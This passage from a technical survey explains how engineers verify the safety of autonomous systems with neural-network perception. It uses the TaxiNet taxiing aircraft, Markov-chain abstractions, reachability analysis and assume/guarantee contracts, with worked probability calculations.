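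In aviation, the required failure rates are too low to verify by testing. US regulators require critical failures in airliners to be "extremely improbable", which Knight and Leveson say means in practice at most one in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Much less testing would be needed if programs failed independently. Two programs that each fail about once in 32,000 hours would then fail in the same hour about once in a billion, and each could be tested in about 11 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to take it as an axiom. An experiment to check it would have to measure the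 rate of joint failures, which would again take about 340,000 years.

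## Models of the whole system at several levels of detail

Joint failure rates describe components that handle the same case at the same moment. A closed loop is harder to assess because one error changes the situation in which the next can occur. TaxiNet's error profile gives the chance of a wrong estimate from a single image, but the system requirement is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway for a whole journey. To check that requirement using the error profile, engineers need a model of the camera, network, controller and aircraft working together over many steps. A complete model would be too large to analyse, so they use an *abstraction*, a simpler model that stands in for a component or system.

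### From pixels to journeys

TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, so each input is 216,000 numbers, which pass through 24 layers. An exact analysis would have to cover every image the camera could produce at each position, in any light and weather, and nobody has a formula for this set of images. The analysis would also have to trace the effects of these images through the network, the controller and the aircraft's movement, then repeat the process with the images from the new position.

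Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For each true position and heading, the table gives the probability of each estimate, taken from the confusion matrices. The table's size depends only on the number of categories, so a network with a billion parameters would not need a larger one. Adding the controller and the aircraft's movement produces a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A further summary can then replace many steps of the chain.

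| Model | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | the estimate for one particular image | how images arise |
| Distribution of estimates | the probability of each estimate at a given position and heading | pixels and the network's inner workings |
| Markov chain | the probability of each next position and heading | the estimates and steering commands in between |
| Sequence of environments | the probability of each outcome after a bright or dark stretch | the individual steps |

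Bensalem and colleagues divide the analysis of AI systems into five levels. They advise using an error rate over all inputs only if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. If the failures are related, they consider it more accurate to analyse the particular input that the system is currently processing.

### What makes an abstraction sound

An abstraction is *sound* if the model includes everything the real system can do. If a sound model has no dangerous behaviours, neither does the real system. But a sound model may also include dangerous behaviours that never occur in the real system, so a failed proof can be a false alarm.

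The definition has to change when a model contains probabilities. In Peper and colleagues' definition, a probabilistic abstraction describes a set of probability distributions, and it is sound if the set includes the real system's distribution. Analysts then look for the least safe distribution in the set. If that distribution is safe 95% of the time, the real system is safe at least that often.

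A table of measured error rates is not sound in this sense, because it describes a single distribution and the measured rates are almost certainly slightly wrong. The usual remedy is to replace each rate with its confidence interval and allow any value in that range in the analysis. Because the intervals may not contain the true rates, the guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

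Rounding causes a separate problem. If a model treats all positions from 1.6 to 4.8 metres right of the line as one state, the same steering command can lead to different next states, depending on where in that band the aircraft is. A sound model must include all of them. Peper and colleagues and Cleaveland and colleagues use *interval Markov decision processes*, which combine intervals for the probabilities with a free choice among possible next states, and the analysis assumes the worst choice each time.

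### Two steps of the TaxiNet chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues built a simpler Markov chain for TaxiNet, with single probabilities and one next state for each command. Its five positions and three headings give 15 working states, and it also has error states for leaving the taxiway and for exceeding the 35-degree heading limit.

If the estimated position is central, the controller steers to straighten the aircraft. If the estimated position is left of the line, the controller turns the aircraft right, unless the estimated heading is already to the right, in which case the aircraft goes straight on. The rules for positions right of the line mirror these. When an aircraft heading straight turns to one side, its heading and position both move one category to that side. An aircraft already heading to one side moves one position further that way if it goes straight on, and passes the heading limit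 if it turns further that way.

The paper includes the code for this chain, so the first steps can be worked through by hand. The figures below were calculated from that code and are not results reported in the paper.

Suppose the aircraft starts on the line and heading straight. The network estimates the position as central with probability 0.842, right with 0.148 and left with 0.010. It estimates the heading as straight with probability 0.675, left with 0.304 and right with 0.021. The controller then steers straight with probability

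0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 = 0.614.

In the first term, both estimates are correct. In the second, the aircraft appears to be right of the line but heading left, back towards it, and in the third it appears to be left of the line but heading right. The two errors cancel in both cases, so the controller keeps the aircraft straight. The controller turns right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121. Wrong turns to the right are more common because the network often misclassifies a straight heading as left.

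A right turn leaves the aircraft right of the line and heading right. At the next step, the controller straightens it with probability 0.764. With probability 0.199 the aircraft goes straight and drifts to the outer band, and with probability 0.037 it turns right again and exceeds the heading limit. The second right turn usually requires the network to estimate the position as central and the heading as left. The chance of reaching an error state this way is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.0098.

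After a wrong left turn, a second one has a probability of 0.00004, because the network recognises left headings well. The total chance of an error state after two steps is therefore about 1%, nearly all of it from turning right. Left turns contribute so little partly because one cell in the confusion matrix is empty, which makes the probability of reading a left heading as right exactly zero. Using the upper end of that cell's interval, 0.18%, would raise the total by only about 0.014 percentage points.

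The aircraft cannot leave the taxiway until the third step. By then, there is a 0.9% chance that it has left the taxiway and a 1.7% chance that it has exceeded the heading limit.

### Checking the chain by computer

The number of possible paths grows with every step, so engineers use *probabilistic model checking*. They write the requirement as a formula, and a program computes the probability that the chain satisfies it. The computation takes every path into account and involves no random sampling. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called PRISM and wrote one of their questions as

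P = ? [F (cte = −1)],

where F means "eventually", cte is the distance category and −1 marks an aircraft off the taxiway. A typical query for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

That speed applies only if each probability is a single number. To get confidence intervals for the whole system, the researchers used a second program, FACT, which treats each measured probability as an unknown. It derives an algebraic formula for the chance of an error, then searches for the formula's lowest and highest values. Both tasks quickly become too large to compute. The researchers could not get beyond a step limit of four within two hours, which allows only three movements of the aircraft because the counter in their code starts at one. For longer journeys, they could therefore calculate the chance of an error but not its confidence interval.

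An abstraction is also a program and can contain mistakes. The printed code for the interval calculation without a run-time guard swaps two counts from the confusion matrix, so a centred aircraft appears to be left of the line in 604 images and right of it in 40, instead of the reverse. If the researchers ran the code as printed, the measured rates would give a 1.5% chance of exceeding the heading limit after two steps, instead of 1.0%.

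### Joining bright and dark stretches

Watson and colleagues build a separate chain for each lighting condition and join the chains together. They define a *scenario* as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, 20 in the case of TaxiNet. They summarise each scenario with a matrix A and a list b. For each starting state, A gives the probability of ending in each working state without an error, and b gives the probability of an error along the way. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

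A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The second formula adds the probability of an error in the first scenario to the probability of completing the first without an error and then having one in the second. The latter probability depends on the state in which the first scenario left the system.

A small example in their paper has two working states. From state 1, the scenario leads to state 1 with probability 0.6, to state 2 with 0.2 and to an error with 0.2. From state 2, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. For a system that starts in state 1 and goes through the scenario twice, the chance of an error is

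0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

If the two runs were independent, each with a 20% chance of an error, the probability of at least one error would be 0.36. The true probability is lower because some of the surviving runs have moved to the safer state.

The table shows the results for TaxiNet over two stretches of 20 steps. In each column, the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting as described, and the analysis otherwise assumes the worst starting state. "Mixed" means the lighting changes at random at every step, in the proportions of the original test set.

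| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the right edge |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Mixed throughout | 30.7% | 39.9% |

An engineer with a single confusion matrix can use only the mixed model. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and much too low for one that taxis in the dark.

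Watson and colleagues also simulated a model racing car on tracks built from left turns, right turns and straights. A small network estimates the car's position and heading from a laser scan. With perfect estimates, the controller would complete any sequence of segments from a good start. With the network's estimates, the chance of crashing or running out of time was at most 6.9% over four right turns, 33.8% over four left turns and zero over four straights. A designer might conclude that the car is ready only for clockwise tracks.

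However, a right turn, two straights and a left turn gave 51.4%, more than four left turns did. The number of left turns alone therefore does not determine the risk. The state in which the car enters the left turn probably matters too, and testing each segment separately from a good start would not reveal this.

### When the sequence is unknown

Engineers often do not know which scenarios a system will meet or in what order. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the starting state that still holds after each scenario. In the example with two states, suppose the chance of being in state 1 is at most 70%. The chance of an error is then at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 17%. (The paper gives 15%, which is too low for these numbers.) Among runs without an error, the chance of being in state 1 afterward is at most 58%, so the condition still holds and the same limit applies to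 the next run. The chance of at least one error in k runs is at most 1 − 0.83ᵏ.

If several scenarios preserve the same condition, the argument covers them in any order. For bright and dark stretches of taxiing, Watson and colleagues proved that the chance of an error is at most 30.6% per stretch, so it could reach 67% after three. For the racing car, the limit was 74% per segment, which makes it almost useless after two segments. The limit fell to 13% on tracks without left turns, and to zero on straight tracks of any length.

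These bounds are loose. The limit of 13% allows a 43% chance of an error over four segments, while the exact calculation for four right turns gave 6.9%, although the two figures cover different starting states. The exact method is also fast once the summaries exist, because joining them takes almost no time. The TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds to compute. Without summaries, PRISM took 482 seconds for one sequence of 64 bright stretches.

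### Analysing the network directly

Engineers can sometimes analyse a network itself instead of summarising its errors. *Reachability analysis* starts with a set of states, such as all positions within a metre of the line. It then computes a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system as modelled is safe for that many steps from any of the starting states. This proof doesn't require an error rate or test data.

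Even one pass through a network is hard to analyse. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) reviews mathematical results on networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Deciding whether any input from one region can produce an output in another is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For some networks that run for an unlimited number of steps, such questions are undecidable, so no program can answer all of them. Practical tools limit the number of steps and slightly overestimate the set of reachable states. The overestimate keeps the analysis sound, but it can grow from step to step and cause false alarms.

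The standard test problems are small. One in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) is a pendulum controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 25 units each. The paper's new method and four established tools all succeeded when the starting set was small. The problems in *POLAR-Express* (2023) include 50 steps of adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another. Networks in such tests receive a few measured quantities, such as an angle or a speed, whereas a TaxiNet image contains 216,000 numbers.

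*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) avoids the problem of large image inputs by training a second network to generate the images. This generator takes a position, a heading and a few extra numbers that account for other variation, and produces a plausible image of the taxiway. Connecting it to the controller's network gives a single network with only a few inputs, which existing tools can analyse. The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the paper also measures how much of the range of plausible images the generator captures.

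*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies the same idea to a taxiing system in which the generator and controller form one eight-layer network. It analyses two steps together as one larger network to reduce the excess that builds up between steps. Each additional step enlarges the network and adds two more inputs, so the method can combine only a few steps.

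Reachability analysis with a generator can show that no image in the generator's range will take the aircraft off the taxiway, but if some image does, the analysis doesn't show how often this will happen. The Markov chain built from a table of error rates gives a probability, but only for images like those in the test set.

Running the whole loop in a simulator avoids the abstraction. In their 381 taxiing trials, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues started the aircraft 5 metres from the line and 10 degrees off course, and added artificial noise to the images. They wanted the aircraft to be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing in at least 90% of cases. It did not meet this target, and they estimated that the limit would have to be 1.9 metres. These trials included every detail in the simulator, but the result applies only to one starting point and one kind of noise, whereas a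 summary of the Markov chain covers all 15 starting states.

### Errors with a memory

The TaxiNet chain draws a new estimate at every step, regardless of the previous one. In the hand calculation, an aircraft that had just made a wrong right turn had only a 3.7% probability of making another. If glare caused the first wrong turn and was still present at the next step, that probability could be much higher. If it were 50%, the chance of an error state after two steps would be 13% instead of 1%.

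Separate scenarios for bright and dark conditions restore only part of this memory. Within each scenario, the chain still treats successive errors as independent, so neither model represents glare that lasts for five steps.

The mixed model is less misleading as an average over many journeys. If about 43% of journeys were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the figures for a centred start would average about 33%, close to the mixed model's 30.7%. The mixed model's main fault would then be that it hides the large difference between bright and dark journeys.

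Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that errors in position and heading are independent, which they call a simplification. The hand calculation relied on this assumption whenever it multiplied the two probabilities. Watson and colleagues avoid the assumption by counting how often each pair of estimates occurs together.

### Environments that change

Both TaxiNet models also assume that error rates stay fixed within an environment. Peper and colleagues allow for some doubt about this in their guarantee. They check whether an old error profile fits a new environment, which gives a confidence of 1 − γ. If the profile fits, the old safety bound still applies. They can then state, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

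Engineers can choose wider intervals, which are more likely to contain the new error rates, but these also allow worse cases and so lower the probability of safety that the analysis can prove. This method still needs labelled data from the new environment, so it cannot help with an environment that nobody has anticipated.

### Coarse states

Dividing a continuous world into a few states can make a model unsound. In the TaxiNet chain, a right turn from the centre always takes the aircraft into the next band. But a real aircraft 1.5 metres left of the line could turn gently right and still be in the central band, which extends 1.6 metres to each side. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that such divisions can introduce inaccuracies and advise taking their error probabilities "with a grain of salt". The figures are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often a real aircraft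 would leave the taxiway.

A sound model avoids this fault but may yield only a weak guarantee. Peper and colleagues divided the area around their simulated agent into square tiles and varied the tile size. With tiles 1 unit wide, they could prove only that the agent had at least a 3.6% chance of reaching its target safely. This minimum rose to 6.7% with tiles of 0.8 units, 69.5% with 0.75 and 99.98% with 0.5. The agent always succeeded in simulation, so the 3.6% bound was valid but useless. Other factors also affected the result, since another experiment in the paper, also with tiles of 0.5 units, gave 69% from the agent's usual starting point.

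The low figures arise because a coarse model allows many transitions that never happen in the real system. Peper and colleagues checked that their model covered every path the real system took, but only about a fifth of the model's transitions also occurred in the real system. The figures could be based on the worst of the other transitions.

Cleaveland and colleagues point out that smaller tiles need more data, because narrower distance bands leave fewer detector outputs in each band, which widens the confidence intervals. They also allow for changes in the detection rate within a band. They estimate these changes from a smooth curve fitted to the data, and their proof assumes that the curve does not understate them. They tested the method on an artificial detector with known detection rates. The predicted range contained the true probability of stopping safely at every band width, but this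 was an easy test because the fitted curve had the same mathematical form as the artificial detector.

Smaller tiles also make the model larger, and each additional quantity the model tracks multiplies the number of tiles. The agent's area was 12 by 12 units, so tiles measuring 0.5 units on each side gave 24 × 24, or 576 tiles. Tracking two more quantities at the same resolution would require 331,776 tiles. Peper and colleagues also analysed a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill. They proved a 99.91% chance of success from two starting points, both close to the goal with the car already at or near top speed. The researchers suggest using small tiles only where they matter most, to reduce the model's size.

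## Contracts between components

The Markov chain for TaxiNet put the camera, network, controller and aircraft into one model, so engineers who change the controller have to analyse the whole model again. Contracts let them analyse each component separately. A *contract* states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold. Engineers can use contracts to check two of the five premises. For Premise 1, they prove that the components' guarantees together imply the system requirement. For Premise 2, they compare what each component assumes with what the components before it guarantee.

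### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) defines a contract as a pair (D, Ω). D contains the inputs the component must handle, and Ω contains the acceptable pairs of input and output. A component satisfies the contract if, for every input in D, Ω contains that input paired with each output the component can produce. For a car's distance detector, D might be all daylight scenes with a vehicle up to 100 metres ahead, and Ω all pairs in which the reported distance is within 2 metres of the true distance.

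A contract does not constrain a component's behavior outside D, the conditions the contract covers. If a laser sensor's guarantee covers only clear weather, any distance it reports in a snowstorm satisfies its contract. Someone other than the sensor's supplier therefore has to make sure the system can handle snow.

One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. A contract that limits the error to 1.5 metres by day and night refines one that limits it to 2 metres by day. But a limit of 1.5 metres by day does not refine a limit of 2 metres by day and night, because it assumes daylight. Sharf and colleagues prove that if one contract refines another, any component that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. They also prove that if the second refines a third, the first refines the third too. A carmaker can therefore divide the contract for a car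 into contracts for its subsystems, and suppliers can divide those again, without anyone rechecking the car's contract.

*Composition* means deriving a contract for connected parts from the contracts of the individual parts. For two parts in series, the combined contract allows an input only if the downstream part can handle everything the upstream part might output for that input. If a detector guarantees an error of at most 2 metres and the controller assumes at most 1 metre, the contracts are incompatible, and engineers can discover this before they build anything.

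### The simplest proof rule

Suppose engineers divide the braking system from the first section into two parts. M₂ is the camera and detector, and M₁ is everything else: the controller, the brakes and the car's motion. The system requirement P is that the car stops at least 1 metre short of a stationary vehicle. The assumption A is that the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres. The proof has two steps:

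1. Show that M₁ achieves P in any system where A holds.
2. Show that M₂ satisfies A.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together achieve P. In the usual notation, ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system which contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The rule is then

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where "true" stands for no assumption and ∥ for connecting the parts. To see why the rule is valid, take any approach by the complete car. M₂ produced the distance estimates, so by step 2 they are all within 2 metres of the truth. A therefore holds during this approach, and by step 1 the car stops in time.

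The stopping-distance calculation was an example of step 1. The only fact it used about the detector was the 2-metre limit, so engineers who retrain the network need to repeat only step 2. Step 2 is the hard one, because it requires showing that a claim about a neural network holds for every image the camera might record.

### When two parts rely on each other

In a closed loop, each part's assumption may depend on the other part. TaxiNet did worst near the edge of the taxiway, so a designer might write these two contracts for a similar system:

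- *Network:* whenever the aircraft is within 5 metres of the centre line, the position estimate is within 1 metre of the truth.
- *Controller and aircraft:* if every estimate so far has been within 1 metre of the truth, the aircraft will be within 5 metres of the line at the next step.

The simple rule does not apply, because neither guarantee holds unconditionally. Nor can the designer conclude from the two contracts together that both guarantees hold, because an aircraft that starts 7 metres from the line and receives wrong estimates violates neither contract.

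The argument becomes sound if the aircraft starts within 5 metres of the line. The first estimate is then accurate, which keeps the aircraft within 5 metres at the next step, so the next estimate is also accurate, and so on. This proof by induction over time works because the controller's guarantee for each step depends only on earlier estimates. All sound rules for circular reasoning need some such ordering, as Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) explain in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. Without one, two programs could each guarantee to send a message once the other has sent one, and both would meet their contracts by waiting forever.

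Induction also requires the contract to hold at every step. If the network violates its contract with a probability of 0.1% at each step, the union bound puts the chance of failure at no more than 10% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

### From programs to neural networks

Contracts come from program verification. In 1969, Tony Hoare described a program by a condition that must hold before it runs and a condition that holds afterwards if the first one was met. This works well for programs that run one after another. In her 1975 dissertation, Susan Owicki dealt with programs that run at the same time and share data, where one program can change a value that another's proof relies on. Her method required programmers to check each program's steps against the other's proof. In 1981, Cliff Jones added two conditions to each program's specification,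 one for the interference it must tolerate and one for the most interference it may cause, so that programmers could again check each program separately.

In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed using contracts for systems that contain neural networks. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle requires the car to stop within three seconds whenever the network outputs "red". The network must in turn output "red" for images of red lights, but nobody can define that set of images. They therefore suggested many small contracts, each covering the inputs close to a group of known examples. The network must give all of those inputs the same label as the examples.

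The researchers had already proved 177 such contracts for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units that advises drones how to avoid collisions. Of these contracts, 52 rule out only particular wrong labels. A network that takes colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million inputs, and a new photograph of a red light may lie far from every known example. The researchers proposed run-time guards for inputs outside the proven regions, but if most real images fall outside them, the guards would trigger most of the time.

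### Emergency braking in ScenicProver

ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract: a mathematical proof, simulated tests, or an assumption that the engineer enters by hand. The program Lean checks the proofs. Pacti, an open-source program for calculating with contracts, performs much of the computation needed to combine contracts.

The braking system is the one from the first section, with three distance sensors and a median filter. The researchers gave its parts these contracts:

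| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | car ahead at least 1.8 m wide | distance within 0.1 m | supplier's promise |
| Laser | no rain or snow | distance within 0.1 m | supplier's promise |
| Median filter | nothing | outputs the median reading | Lean proof |
| All sensors and filter | radar's or laser's assumption fails | distance within 0.1 m | simulated tests |
| Speedometer | nothing | correct speed | assumption |
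| Controller | nothing | full braking when the reading is below a threshold | Lean proof |
| Brakes | nothing | full braking cuts the speed by a set amount at each step | assumption, in at least 99% of cases |

The learned camera system has no contract, but the median is accurate whenever both suppliers' promises apply. Both apply in 35% of the cases in the simulated mix of traffic and weather. The tool runs simulations for the other 65%.

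The researchers introduced an operation called *weak merge* to join the two sensor contracts. It draws cases from the full mix, counts a case as a pass without simulating it if both suppliers' assumptions hold, and simulates it otherwise. The result is one contract for all conditions, with a lower bound on how often it holds. The tool then composes this contract with those for the speedometer, controller and brakes.

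The last step is to show that the composition refines the system requirement that the car always stay more than 5 metres behind the one in front. The system contract assumes that the car starts at rest and far enough back, and it limits both cars' speed and acceleration. The researchers had to write this proof by hand because no algorithm can settle every question in the kind of arithmetic it involves.

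Simulation time was limited to eight hours. The merged contract for the sensors held in at least 95.59% of cases, with 99.9% confidence. By the union bound, the system requirement therefore holds in at least

95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%

of cases. Without the suppliers' promises, simulating all conditions for eight hours gave 92.55% for the sensors and 91.55% for the system. The confidence in each system figure is 99.8%, the product of 99.9% for the sensors and 99.9% for the brakes.

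Their other example is a drone that must fly along a wall without coming within 1 metre of the wall or the floor. It must also move closer to either surface when it is too far away. The drone gets its position from satellite navigation and from a camera combined with motion sensors. Each has an assumed guarantee, the first for good satellite reception and the second for light wind. After eight hours, the analysis with contracts gave a bound of 99.81%, while simulating the whole drone in all conditions gave 99.61%, both at 99.9% confidence.

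The researchers took a long time to write the proofs for the car, but the coding agent Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements directly from the contracts and Lean checks each proof, so a faulty proof from an agent would not pass. Neither program can detect a contract that specifies the wrong requirement.

### What the comparison takes for granted

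The drone result shows most clearly that the better bound comes entirely from the proofs and the assumed contracts, not from extra simulation. No simulated flight failed in either analysis. The baseline had 1,752 successful flights, and the analysis with contracts had 1,738. The analysis with contracts also counted 1,980 cases as successes without simulating them, because the drone was within the conditions covered by the assumed contracts.

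The comparison for the car is harder to interpret. Vin and colleagues describe the baseline as testing the system as a whole, but it tests the sensors in all conditions and then adds the same 99% for the brakes. It does not measure how often the simulated car came too close to the one in front. That probably happened less often than the sensors failed, since a single reading 0.2 metres off breaks the sensors' contract but seldom puts the car in danger. A direct test might therefore have given a figure higher than 91.55%.

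The larger sample also accounts for little of the car's gain. The sensors passed in 93.88% of the baseline's 3,594 usable runs and in 96.43% of the 5,519 cases that the other analysis counted. This difference accounts for 2.55 of the 3.04 percentage points gained, and the other 0.49 comes from greater precision.

The two pass rates should have been about equal. In the conditions without guarantees, the sensors failed in 5.4% of runs. If they never failed in the other 35% of cases, the overall failure rate would be about 3.5%, but the baseline rate was 6.1%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Either the simulated sensors sometimes failed to meet their suppliers' guarantees, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way. If the guarantees did not hold in the simulation, the 94.59% bound does not apply to the simulated car.

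The sensors are heavily simplified. Each takes the true distance from the simulator and adds an error, and for the "learned" camera system that error is a little random noise. No neural network processed an image in the braking example, so it demonstrates how to combine evidence but not how to obtain it about a real network. The researchers also leave the difference between the simulator and real roads to future work.

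The theory assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but the confidence here would be almost the same without that assumption. The sensors' figure and the brakes' figure each have at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is too high is at most 0.2%, even if the two are related, so the confidence would still be at least 99.8%.

### Writing down what a detector must do

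The main objection to contracts for learned components is that these components usually have no specification, so nobody can write down a guarantee such as "sees pedestrians correctly". In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had no agreed definition of correctness for neural networks.

One reply is that the rest of the system seldom needs a full definition of correctness. A braking controller needs a distance, and testers can compare an estimated distance with a measured one, so the contract can limit the estimation error without referring to pixels. This works well for an aircraft's position or the gap to the car ahead, but less well for pedestrians, because when a detector misses someone completely, there is no estimate whose error the contract could limit. The contract must therefore also require the detector to report every object of a certain kind, and testers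 must decide which objects count.

They can make this easier by choosing a broader category. A contract for the car in Tempe could have required a position and a speed for every large object on the road, whatever its label. But a detector could meet that contract and still report shadows as objects, so the contract would also need to limit false alarms.

Engineers can also learn the size of the permitted error from data. A *perception contract* gives, for each true state of the system, a set of estimates that the perception component may output. The contract must meet two conditions, *conformance*, which means the component's estimates always fall within these sets, and *correctness*, which means the system would be safe with any estimates from them. Very wide sets make conformance easy but are useless for proving safety, so the difficulty is to meet both conditions at once.

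*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds a perception contract for a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position from them. The method samples positions and lighting conditions, then fits a typical estimate for each position and a radius around it wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes everywhere the aircraft could go if each estimate fell anywhere within the radius. If the aircraft could leave its permitted corridor, the method removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divides up the starting positions and tries again.

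After 12 rounds, the researchers had a contract that proved the landing safe for a range of lighting conditions. It excluded normal daylight as unsafe when the sun stood at certain angles, because glare hid the runway points, though the same sun made some dim conditions safe. The aircraft left the corridor in eight of 10 simulated landings under excluded conditions.

The proof requires full conformance, but the researchers aimed for only 90% and measured 92.4%. They also simulated 30 landings under the permitted conditions, in which about 98.6% of the estimates conformed. That leaves around 14 estimates per landing outside the contract, so the proof does not strictly apply to a typical landing. All 30 landings stayed in the corridor, although one left the region the method predicted. The 30 successes alone are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about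 10%.

In a second example, a racing drone, the contract contained just 72.4% of the estimates. All 20 simulated flights under the permitted conditions succeeded, and 19 of the 20 under other conditions failed. In both examples the contracts seem to separate safe conditions from dangerous ones well, though they do not prove the system safe.

Incomplete conformance is a general problem for this approach. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), earlier work used perception contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane, but could check conformance only on data because the perception system is too complex to analyse. Like an error profile, a learned contract also depends on the conditions the engineers sampled, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

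A contract can also help the system cope with errors while it runs. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes an inverse contract, which takes an estimate and gives the set of true states that could have produced it. A controller that used these sets landed a small drone safely despite large perception errors.

### Probabilities per estimate and per journey

A probabilistic contract holds with some probability, but what that probability measures can differ between contracts. The 90% in the landing example is the share of single estimates that conform. The 95.59% in the braking example is the share of whole drives in which every distance reading is accurate, because Vin and colleagues wrote "always" into the contract.

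The union bound can combine the brakes' 99% directly only with a figure for whole drives. To convert a figure for single estimates into one for whole drives, engineers need to know how errors cluster. If 1% of estimates break the contract and each drive has 1,000 estimates, almost 100% of drives would contain a violation when errors are independent, but only 1% would when the errors are concentrated in drives where every estimate is wrong.

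### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

Engineers can start by calculating what the rest of the system needs from the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for the TaxiNet taxiing system in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They first checked that the controller keeps the aircraft safe when all the network's estimates are correct. They then allowed the network to output anything, and used a program to trace backwards from each error state to find which estimates would lead there.

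Forbidding exactly those estimates gives the *weakest assumption*, which admits every network that keeps the aircraft safe and no others. Computing it requires no images or error rates.

In their coarsest model, position and heading have three categories each, so there are nine possible estimates. Suppose the aircraft is right of the line and heading further right. Only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway, and the controller turns left for three of the nine estimates:

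- right of the line and heading right, which is correct;
- right of the line and heading straight;
- in the centre and heading right.

All three estimates meet the derived requirement, because the two wrong ones lead to the same command as the correct one. An ordinary accuracy test would count the two wrong ones as errors. If errors in position and heading are independent, the paper's error rates imply that the network's estimate in this situation is fully correct 31% of the time and acceptable 74% of the time. When the aircraft is right of the line and heading straight, the figures are 41% and 88%.

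This answers much of the objection about specifications, because engineers can state what the network must do without defining what a taxiway looks like. The researchers' industrial partner uses such derived requirements to decide what to require of a network. But the calculation does not show that any network meets them. TaxiNet does not, since it gives an unacceptable estimate 26% of the time in the situation above. The requirements also depend on the coarse model of the aircraft's movement.

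The requirements refer to the aircraft's true position, which is known during testing but not in operation. The researchers therefore derived another assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates, so the aircraft could check it while taxiing. This assumption is stricter because it uses less information. It has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 position categories, the sizes are 301 and 92,709 states, and the calculation took 82 seconds. However, the probability that TaxiNet violates this assumption at least once approaches 100% as the journey gets longer.

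### Computing contracts automatically

Engineers wrote most of the contracts above by hand, and a mistake in one can be hard to notice. Pacti can compute the contract of a connected system from those of its parts, but it originally could not handle statements about time, such as "the car moves again infinitely often". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended it to a widely used class of such statements.

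The test case was a simplified emergency brake. A supervisor sets a target speed according to the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows the target to within 0.5 m/s. The supervisor receives an urgent signal when the obstacle is within 10 metres and a warning between 10 and 15 metres. With no signal, it tells the vehicle to keep moving and may choose any target speed in m/s between a tenth and a fifth of the distance in metres. The vehicle's contract covers a moving vehicle only for targets of at least 2 m/s. At 16 metres, the supervisor may choose 1.6 m/s, and the vehicle's guarantee then no longer applies.

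Pacti found this conflict, which neither contract mentions, when it composed the two. It added the assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever no signal is active. Since a signal is active only up to 15 metres, the obstacle must never be between 15 and 20 metres away. A car approaching a stationary obstacle would normally pass through that range, so engineers would have to change one of the contracts, for example by letting the vehicle accept slower targets.

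Pacti can also compute the contract of a missing part by working backwards from the system requirement, much as in the TaxiNet example. This operation is called the *quotient*. Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle d metres away over the next second, so its speed can be at most d − 1 m/s. The vehicle may exceed its target speed by 0.5 m/s, so the supervisor must set a target of at most d − 1.5 m/s. Pacti derived this limit, along with a requirement to keep making progress when the road is clear, and confirmed that the existing supervisor meets both. Computing the composition and the quotient took about a second.

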